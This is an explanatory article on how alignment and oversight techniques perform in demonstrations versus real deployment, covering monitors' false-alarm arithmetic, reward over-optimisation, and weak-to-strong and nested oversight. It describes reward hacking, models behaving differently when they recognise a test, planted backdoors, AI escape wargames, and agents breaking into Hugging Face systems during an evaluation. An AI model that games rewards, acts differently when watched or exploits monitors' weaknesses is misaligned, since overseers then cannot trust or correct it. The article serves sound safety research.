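# Announced and delivered performance of AI alignment and oversight techniques at scale

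## What is being compared, and how is the difference measured?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and oversight is the checking of what those systems do. Most techniques for both are for large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Announced performance is the result reported for a technique in a paper, a demonstration or a test before release, such as how much a training method lowers the rate of harmful answers or what share of attacks a monitoring program catches. Some techniques are then used to train commercial models or run on the conversations of millions of people. Delivered performance is the result measured for the same technique in that setting. It can be better or worse than the announced performance, and for some techniques only the announced figure exists.

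The announced and delivered results must come from the same technique. If a company runs a published method on a smaller, cheaper model and changes the threshold for raising an alarm, it has not tested the published claim, though it may have learned something more useful.

### How developers train a model, and where the techniques come in

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The resulting base model has a great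 deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones.

Developers shape a model's habits in post-training, by giving it examples of good answers to imitate and then rewarding it for good answers of its own. When a computer can check an answer, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, the check can serve as the reward. Most behaviour has no such check, so developers ask people which of two or more answers is better. People cannot grade every answer in a training run, so developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model can score any answer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a variant, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI system compares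 the answers, guided by written principles.

Training optimises a stand-in for what people want. If the graders favoured long or flattering answers, the reward model learns the same preference, and the score can keep rising without the answers improving. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists needless length among the known faults, and Bengio and colleagues list flattery.

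RLHF and its relatives form the family of techniques that shape behaviour: they change the model itself. The other family watches. A monitor is a model or program that reads another model's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. It may be a language model with instructions to look for harmful content, or a classifier, which is a model trained to sort cases into kinds such as harmful and harmless. It may also be a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the internal activity of the watched model instead of its words. Some monitors read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many current models produce before an answer or an action. A flag can lead to a blocked answer, a closed session or a human reviewer's desk. (Developers also remove dangerous material from training data and restrict who may use a model; the Forum treats those as separate kinds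 of measure.)

Monitors are easier to measure than trained-in behaviour because evaluators can count hits and false alarms. Trained-in behaviour has to hold across every request anyone might make, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, concedes that the field "currently lacks reliable methods to assess alignment effectiveness". That problem applies to announced figures as much as to delivered ones.

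### Five stages at which a result can arise

A figure for either family can come from any of five stages in a technique's life, and it is hard to interpret unless the stage is given.

- A small research model. Experiments are cheap and outsiders can often repeat them, but the model may be far less capable than anything on sale.
- A frontier model in a test. Frontier models are the most capable of their time. The testers choose the tasks and usually know the right answers.
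- A production training run, meaning the run that creates a model the company will actually use or sell. The technique now has to work next to every other goal of that run.
- Internal use. Staff at the company work with the model, sometimes long before the public can.
- Public use. The model handles production traffic, the real conversations and tasks of its users, some of whom set out to defeat the safeguards.

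Announced figures mostly come from research models and tests, while delivered figures mostly come from production training, internal use and public use. A single paper can cover more than one stage. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI ran the same kind of experiment on a series of models up to GPT-4, spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute. They made no claim about production, presented their methods as proofs of concept and said they did not recommend deploying them. When a technique is announced on those terms, the lack of a delivered figure does not count as a shortfall.

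A technique's measured performance does not always fall when it moves to real use. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers want a cautious estimate, so they give their red teams (people who attack a system to test it) at least as much access as they expect a real adversary to have, such as the model's weights or a higher limit on requests. A safeguard that often fails against such a team may fail less often in public. But attackers learn, so a figure from the month of release can soon be out of date.

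### Hits, misses and false alarms

Recall is the share of real problems that a monitor or reviewer catches. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real problems, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The base rate is how often the problem occurs in the traffic, regardless of which monitor is used.

The same monitor can do very well on a test set and poorly in production if the base rate of harmful conversations differs. For example, a hypothetical monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is tested on a set in which half the conversations are harmful. About 99% of the conversations it flags there are harmful. In production traffic, where one conversation in a thousand is harmful, that share falls to about 8%.

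| | Test set | Production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful (base rate) | 1,000 (50%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| Harmful and flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmful and missed | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless and flagged | 10 | 999 |
| Harmless and passed | 990 | 98,901 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |

In the test nearly every alarm is genuine. In production eleven out of twelve are false, though the monitor is no worse at telling harmful from harmless. The general relation is:

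precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When problems are rare, most alarms come from harmless traffic. For even half of the production alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 1% to about 0.09%.

Making the monitor stricter about what it flags usually raises precision and lowers recall. The Frontier Model Forum calls this trade-off inherent, and notes that systems built for high recall often refuse harmless requests or slow the product down. A recall figure is therefore incomplete without a false-positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

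In real use, precision is also much easier to measure than recall. Reviewers can measure precision by counting the genuine alarms, but for recall they also need to know about the problems that nobody flagged. In the production column above, the monitor passed 98,911 conversations, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer who read a thousand of those at random would find no harmful ones nine times out of ten. Evaluators can plant known problems in the traffic or wait for complaints, but planted problems may be easier to catch than natural ones, and complaints cover only what users notice. Every delivered recall figure depends on a workaround of this kind, so it helps to know which one was used.

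### Performance gap recovered

Counts of this kind require someone who can tell a real problem from a false alarm. Research on scalable oversight needs a different measure because it studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. Burns and colleagues proposed one for weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model learns from the labels or feedback of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for a future human supervisor who understands less than the system they supervise.

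Their procedure yields three scores on the same task. The researchers train a small model on correct labels and record its score, the weak performance. That model then labels fresh examples, mistakes included, and the researchers train a large model on those labels; its score is the weak-to-strong performance. Finally they train the large model on correct labels, to see what it can do with ideal supervision, and call the result the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from weak to ceiling that the method covers. In the form that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out, with "method" for the weak-to-strong score:

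PGR = (method − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 90%. A large model trained on the supervisor's labels that gets 75% right has a PGR of 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. If a better training method raises its accuracy to 84%, the PGR is 0.8. A PGR of 0 means the large model is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes. The PGR is negative if the large model does worse than its supervisor, so a model that gets 54% right has a PGR of −0.2.

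PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a measurement error of one percentage point in the method's score changes PGR by 0.5. PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the supervisor, method and ceiling scores.

A more serious limitation of PGR is that computing its ceiling requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that these will not exist for tasks that humans cannot evaluate, which are the tasks the approach is meant for. PGR can therefore be calculated in experiments but not in the approach's intended use, where delivered performance would have to be measured another way.

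The experiments may also be easier than the real problem. The large models were pre-trained on a great deal of human writing, so they already had human-level capabilities to elicit. Burns and colleagues suspect that superhuman knowledge would be harder to elicit. They also expect future models to represent human behavior in detail. Such models might learn to reproduce their supervisors' errors, a failure that is probably easier to avoid when the supervisor is a small language model.

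### Who can measure what

Most delivered figures have to come from the developers, because they hold the conversations, the monitors' logs and the training records. They could also use this data to check pre-release forecasts against what happened after release. Outsiders can send prompts to a public model and count its failures, and they can experiment freely on open-weight models, which anyone can download. But they mostly can't see production traffic or test models that a company uses only internally. Bengio and colleagues count this among the field's "information asymmetries", since developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal evaluations, but leave much of this undisclosed. Developers have some legitimate reasons for withholding information, such as protecting trade secrets, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations.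 Outsiders can't solve the problem by replicating the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Measuring what a safeguard contributes requires a model's results both with and without it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that companies rarely evaluated both versions, used no standard methods, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. In a shorter article, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the same researchers noted that OpenAI had published both kinds of result for its model o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without reporting results for the safeguarded versions, while Google had reported results for the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5 but not for one without safeguards. The researchers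 found no reported safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the examples are no guide to any company's current practice.

Bowen and colleagues also ran a small experiment to show why it matters how a model performs without its safeguards. They tested four models on knowledge questions about hazardous chemistry, mild enough not to trigger a refusal, and then rewrote the questions as requests from someone building a weapon. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with less than 15% of the rewritten requests. But o1 had answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly and Gemini only 45%, so o1's refusals mattered far more. GPT-4o scored about the same as o1 on the knowledge questions but complied with half of the rewritten requests. The researchers used the knowledge scores as a proxy for performance without safeguards because they had no access to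 the unsafeguarded models.

### Evidence from real use

Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence of how effective safeguards are across the many real uses of general-purpose AI, and they ask for more data from deployment. They do not conclude that safeguards fail. They rate filters on inputs and outputs as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though somewhat vulnerable to determined attackers. They also show that prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, succeeded less often against newer models, though still at a relatively high rate. Developers reported those results from tests shortly after each release, with ten attempts per attack, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real attackers succeed.

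The caution stems from what they call the "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study they cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. In another, researchers examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Neither study tested a safeguard, but both found faults that the usual scores did not reveal. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the model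 repository Hugging Face during an evaluation, a United Nations scientific panel still would not say whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

Techniques vary widely in how much they are used in production. Almost all developers of leading models use adversarial training, in which they attack the model and train it to withstand the attack. Methods that interpret a model's internal workings, or prove properties of it mathematically, had seen little production use when Bengio and colleagues wrote. They consider methods in which AI helps people evaluate complex work to be of limited reliability so far, and add that the public does not know how much developers rely on these methods to train the most advanced models. For that part of scalable oversight, an outsider cannot tell whether a figure for delivered performance is missing because nobody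 uses the technique or because nobody has published the result.

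## Why would a technique do worse at scale than in its demonstration?

A technique can do worse in use than in its demonstration even if its developers measured it honestly and changed nothing afterwards. "Scale" can mean a larger model or a larger deployment with more users and more actions to check, and some of the causes described below depend on only one of these.

### Rare problems and too many alerts

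Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It watches AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code. The agents take ten million actions a day, of which 100 are bad. The monitor flags 99 of the bad actions and 99,999 of the harmless ones, so only about one alert in a thousand is for a bad action.

Test sets contain a much higher share of problems than real traffic does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore warns against inferring much about deployed monitors from F1, a common score that combines precision and recall. For example, the failure detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) had a precision of about 0.97 to 0.99 on a pool of 165 agent runs. But 144 of those runs were failures, so a detector that flagged every run would have had a precision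 of 0.87.

Precision drops when the monitor moves from the test to real traffic, then stays the same as traffic grows, provided the proportion of bad actions doesn't change. If the agents become better behaved, precision drops again, even though the monitor is no worse. If bad actions become ten times rarer, for example, only one alert in ten thousand is real.

The number of alerts grows with traffic, and reviewers have to read them. If they can read 1,000 alerts a day and pick them at random from the 100,000, they will find about one of the 99 real ones. The monitor and its reviewers together then catch about 1% of real cases, even though the monitor's recall is still 99%.

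One remedy is to raise the threshold so that the monitor flags only the most suspicious actions, but it then misses more of the bad ones. The table shows this tradeoff, assuming that the monitor gives each action a suspicion score and that the scores of harmless and bad actions form two bell curves of equal width.

| False-positive rate | False alerts per day | Bad actions flagged, of 100 | Share of alerts that are real |
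|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 94 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 82 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 65 | 39% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the staff can read nearly every alert and will find most of the 82 bad actions. This system is much better than the first one, even though recall falls from 99% to 82%.

Companies also raise thresholds because false alarms interrupt users. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) lists unnecessary interventions and overwhelmed human overseers as consequences of a high false-alarm rate, and developers of AI code reviewers tune their products for precision for similar reasons. Some monitors can't reach a low enough false-alarm rate at any threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if a monitor gives its highest possible score to one harmless case in 200, every threshold that flags anything has a false-alarm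 rate of at least 0.5%.

A second monitor could recheck the alerts. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the 100,000 false alerts to 1,000 and keep 98 of the real ones. Two monitors built on similar models will probably misjudge many of the same actions, so the improvement would be smaller.

### The best of many attempts

Researchers usually test several versions of a technique, varying the prompt, the training settings and the random seed. They often report the version that did best, and its score is partly due to luck.

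Suppose a team builds sixteen versions of a monitor, each with a true catch rate of 80%, and tests each version on its own sample of 100 problems. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best of sixteen such scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so if the team reports the best score, it can expect to announce about 87% and deliver 80%. The best score would average about 84% with four versions, or about 82% with sixteen versions tested on 1,000 problems each.

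Usually some versions really are better than others. For this case Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected overstatement on a fresh test set as

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws (1.03 for four versions, 1.77 for sixteen). If the real differences between the sixteen monitors also have a standard deviation of 4 points, then σ is 5.7 and h² is 0.5. The winner scores about 90% and its true recall is about 85%. It was worth picking the winner, but half of its apparent advantage is luck.

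Hu and Tang also measured the effect in practice by having language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions and solving maths problems. They kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small test set. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen items. With 256 test items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. They reused the same items in every round, so errors could carry over between rounds, which the formula does not cover. They did not test an alignment technique, but the statistics do not depend on what the score measures.

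The remedy is to test the winner again on new items. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026) suggest the problem is small when one option is clearly best, and largest when samples are small and the options nearly tie.

Selection can also happen in public rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. The same effect can appear across a field even if no company does this. If twenty groups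 each test one method and readers remember only the best result, that result probably overstates how well the method works.

### Training against an imperfect measure

Training against a reward model is also a kind of selection from an enormous number of possible answers. Researchers call it over-optimisation, or reward hacking, when the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving or get worse.

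In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this overoptimisation at OpenAI. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They scored the results with the gold model.

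They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n sampling, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of KL, they fitted the gold reward with these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25 to keep the arithmetic easy.

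| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, but the score appeared to rise roughly linearly with d at large distances. A developer who watched only that score would see steady progress past the peak.

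Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed, a fixed share of every gain in the score is a gain in true reward. (The share is the same ratio of variances as h² in the selection formula.) The true reward would rise more slowly than the score but never fall.

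Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data reduced over-optimisation, while the size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the training than a 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This compares only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warned that the pattern might break once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

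*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same hump-shaped curve in three methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less. Size may have helped because, in these methods, the language model in effect also serves as the reward model.

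*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the role of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clear scaling law. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 40%, and optimising harder without more data risks over-optimisation. The paper's experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, but not human preferences or full reinforcement learning.

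Collecting new feedback during training also helps, though each additional round adds less. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the true reward. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models exploit flawed measures more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that larger models earned more proxy reward and less true reward in several reinforcement learning environments, and the drop in true reward was sometimes sudden. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models hacked less, especially with a better reward, but some hacking remained at 32 billion parameters.

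In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests for single features, then ran hidden tests that combined the features. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests. The difference between visible and hidden pass rates was smaller for stronger models, but its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference as reward hacking, although some of it is probably ordinary failure at a harder task. Since companies give stronger models longer tasks, the effects of model strength and program size may partly cancel out in practice.

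### Inputs that change after the test

A technique's average score depends on the mix of cases, even if its performance on each kind of case stays the same. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attempts to steal data and 60% of attempts to sabotage code. On a test set with nine theft attempts for every sabotage attempt, its recall is 91.5%. If real traffic contains equal numbers of both, its recall is 77.5%.

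Real traffic also contains inputs that nobody thought to test, and a larger deployment probably brings in more languages, professions and unusual uses. If a safeguard fails on one request in a million, a test with 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. At the same rate, the safeguard will fail about ten times a day in a service that handles ten million requests a day.

The monitored model may also change. Some detectors look for departures from a reference set of trusted runs, and each update to the agent can cause errors by making that set out of date. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* includes a separate test for this, with both the old reference set and a recalibrated one.

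### People who adapt

Attackers choose inputs that get past the safeguard. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, and attempts succeed independently, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since variations on the same trick tend to fail together. But attackers can also learn from their failures and share what works, which a fixed set of test prompts cannot reproduce. Ordinary users also adapt, though less, by rewording a request after a refusal.

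A larger deployment gives more people a reason to attack the model. The effect of model size is less clear. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, collects mixed findings. "Many-shot" jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour, needed fewer examples to work on larger models. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. A third comparison, within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, found no relation between size and vulnerability to attack.

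Canale also reanalysed public data on small text classifiers trained to withstand attacks. The compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much compute, which is a smaller share of its training budget. Defenders can also update their safeguards, so delivered performance may fall after release and then recover.

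### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can bias an announced figure, and a larger test set won't correct the bias. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of test cases, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use is 9.5%.

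Suppose that a new training method makes the model recognise 98% of tests and changes nothing else. The measured rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the developers announce a tenfold improvement, although the rate in actual use is unchanged.

This loss would grow with model size if larger models were better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they are, based on 15 models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that this ability did not rise steadily with size in the Qwen 2.5 family and declined with size in Gemma 2. Both papers studied open models much smaller than current frontier models. Also, a model that can recognise a test may not behave differently during it.

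### Which losses grow with scale?

| Mechanism | Larger deployment | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare problems | More alerts, same precision | Lower precision if the model misbehaves less often |
| Raised thresholds | Recall falls if traffic grows faster than review staff | No direct effect |
| Selection of the best result | One-time drop | One-time drop |
| Over-optimisation | No direct effect | Mixed evidence if the flawed measure stays the same; smaller loss if the reward model also grows |
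| Changed inputs | More untested cases; new drops after updates | Unclear |
| Adapting attackers | More attempts and more sharing | Mixed evidence |
| Evaluation awareness | No direct effect | Worse if recognition improves and changes behaviour |

A shortfall in delivered performance is therefore weak evidence that a technique "does not scale". If selection caused the shortfall, the technique will do no worse on the next model, but it will probably do worse if the cause was training ever harder against a fixed reward model.

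Canale proposes testing this separately for each risk by measuring the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target on models of different sizes, then fitting a power law, effort = a × N^α, where N is model size. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than model size, so larger models are relatively easier to make safe. If α is above 1, safety work takes a growing share of the budget.

In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. The estimate for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to classify. The first two results favour larger models, although the slopes rose towards 1 at the larger sizes. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. When the trigger was known, training removed the backdoor with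 at most 256 examples, but general safety training failed to remove it at four of five sizes.

Small experiments may underestimate these exponents. If the total effort is a sum of power laws, the term with the largest exponent eventually dominates, but it can contribute very little in small models. Canale proves that a fit to small models will then underestimate how fast the effort grows in large ones.

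## Can weaker overseers still supervise stronger models as the difference grows?

When people can't check a model's work, another model may be able to. A model from the previous generation is a natural choice because people have had longer to study it, but it will usually be less able than the model it checks. Experiments since 2023 suggest that the size of the difference in ability predicts success less well than whether the task favours the overseer and whether the overseer can use the help it gets.

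### Learning from a weaker supervisor's labels

The starting point is the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, which used 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The larger model nearly always beat the smaller one that supervised it, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between tasks.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
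|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest models | Rewarding the large model for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 0.4 when the gap was small | A chain of intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the same conversations with the human ratings removed |

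The confidence method encourages the large model to keep its own answer when it confidently disagrees with the supervisor's label. On the language datasets, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap between supervisor and student. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and on some datasets it didn't help. Burns and colleagues developed the method without using GPT-4 or about half the language datasets, so the gain is unlikely to be mostly the result of choosing a method that scored well by chance.

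Reward modelling, on which RLHF depends, had the worst result. The extra training improved its PGR by only about 10–20%. Burns and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy but did not train a language model against it, so the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured would reduce performance further. Researchers, and more recently AI agents, have since looked for better weak-to-strong methods.

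### Oversight as a game with ratings

A PGR describes one pair of models. To see how oversight changes across many pairs, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated it as a game. The overseer is the Guard, and the model that tries to get past it is the Houdini. Each has an Elo score, a rating calculated from wins and losses as in chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

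p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in eleven.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game, and every model has one as Guard and another as Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared them with general ability, for which they used Chatbot Arena scores. They expected each game rating to follow a line with two plateaus:

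- Below some level of general ability g₁, the model can't play at all, and its rating stays at a minimum.
- Between g₁ and g₂, the rating rises by α points for every point of general ability.
- Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, and more ability doesn't help.

Tic-tac-toe has a low upper plateau, since two perfect players always draw. The researchers found all three phases in a simple counting game between programs written by language models. They then ran four games that resemble oversight more closely.

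| Game | How it works | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers, and the Guard picks one | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers (Guards) discuss and vote to find one hidden Mafia player (Houdini) | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | The Houdini hides a fault in a program, and the Guard inspects the code | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
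| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it; a third model decides what happens | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is barely above chance, since a judge who guesses will be right half the time. It is far higher than the estimates for the other games, but a player who acts at random in those games almost never wins.

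In the backdoor game, more capable Houdinis won more often because they were better at producing a working fault, meaning one that passed the program's original tests and gave a wrong output on a chosen input. They were no better at hiding a fault once they had one. The 10.0% figure depends on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data, because even the strongest Houdinis won hardly more than half their games against the weakest Guards.

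All four percentages share this problem. The tested models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points on Chatbot Arena, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, short of 400. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which is much weaker than current models. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of ability, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Nested oversight

The percentages in the table already include the help the Guard gets from nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises one that is slightly more able. If that succeeds, the newly trusted model supervises the next, and so on up to the strongest. Each step is easier than a single large one, but every step has to succeed.

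Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps. Let G be the difference in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and D the final Houdini's game rating minus the first Guard's. If both ratings rise by one point per point of general ability, the chance that n equal steps all succeed is

p(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

The results for a general gap of 400 are:

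| Steps | No domain gap (D = 0) | Domain gap of 400 (D = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

With D = 0, the game strongly favours the overseer. The Guard is level with a Houdini of much greater general ability, so it would be 400 points ahead of an equally able one. Overseeing in a single step uses up that whole advantage. With two steps, each Guard faces a Houdini only 200 points more able, so it keeps a 200-point lead in the game and has a 76% chance of winning. The probability of winning both games is 0.58. A third step makes each game easier still for the Guard, but adds another chance to fail.

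If a game is even between equally able players, and the Guard is 400 points weaker than its opponent (D = 400), splitting the gap into two equal steps lowers the chance of success. Each Guard is then 200 points behind and has a 24% chance of winning. Both win about 6% of the time, compared with about 9% for a single Guard facing the full gap.

Nesting therefore helps only if the task gives the overseer a large enough advantage over an equally able opponent. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when D equals G, and their calculations suggest the same when D is larger. If the game overwhelmingly favours the Guard, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, or about 2.3 for a gap of 400.

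Developers would also have to repeat the process for later models. If each round succeeded 99% of the time and any failure were permanent, the chance of no failure would drop below half after 69 rounds.

Engels and colleagues did not run a chain of this kind. They measured single games and calculated the rest, assuming that the outcome of one step does not affect the next. They also told the Houdinis to deceive instead of training them to, and a model that role-plays an escape may be unable to carry one out. The backdoors were short and often obvious to people, while real attacks can spread across many files. In the debates, the two Houdinis always opposed each other, though advanced models might cooperate to fool the judge.

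Burns and colleagues had already tested a real chain of supervision, using labels instead of games. A small model's labels trained the first of two intermediate-sized models, and each of these then labelled examples for the next larger model. This improved PGR in chess, particularly for the largest students, but helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all in reward modelling, where a remedy was most needed. Their explanation is that a wider gap between models had reduced PGR only in chess, so smaller steps had less to fix elsewhere.

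### Debate with a weaker judge

Debate is the best-tested way to help a weak overseer. In the original 2018 proposal, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or weaker model decides between them. The proposal's premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model.

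Many of the early experiments used reading comprehension tasks in which the debaters could read a long text and the judge could not. In 2022, short debates did not help judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when skilled people did the debating, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, reported positive results with language models as debaters, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

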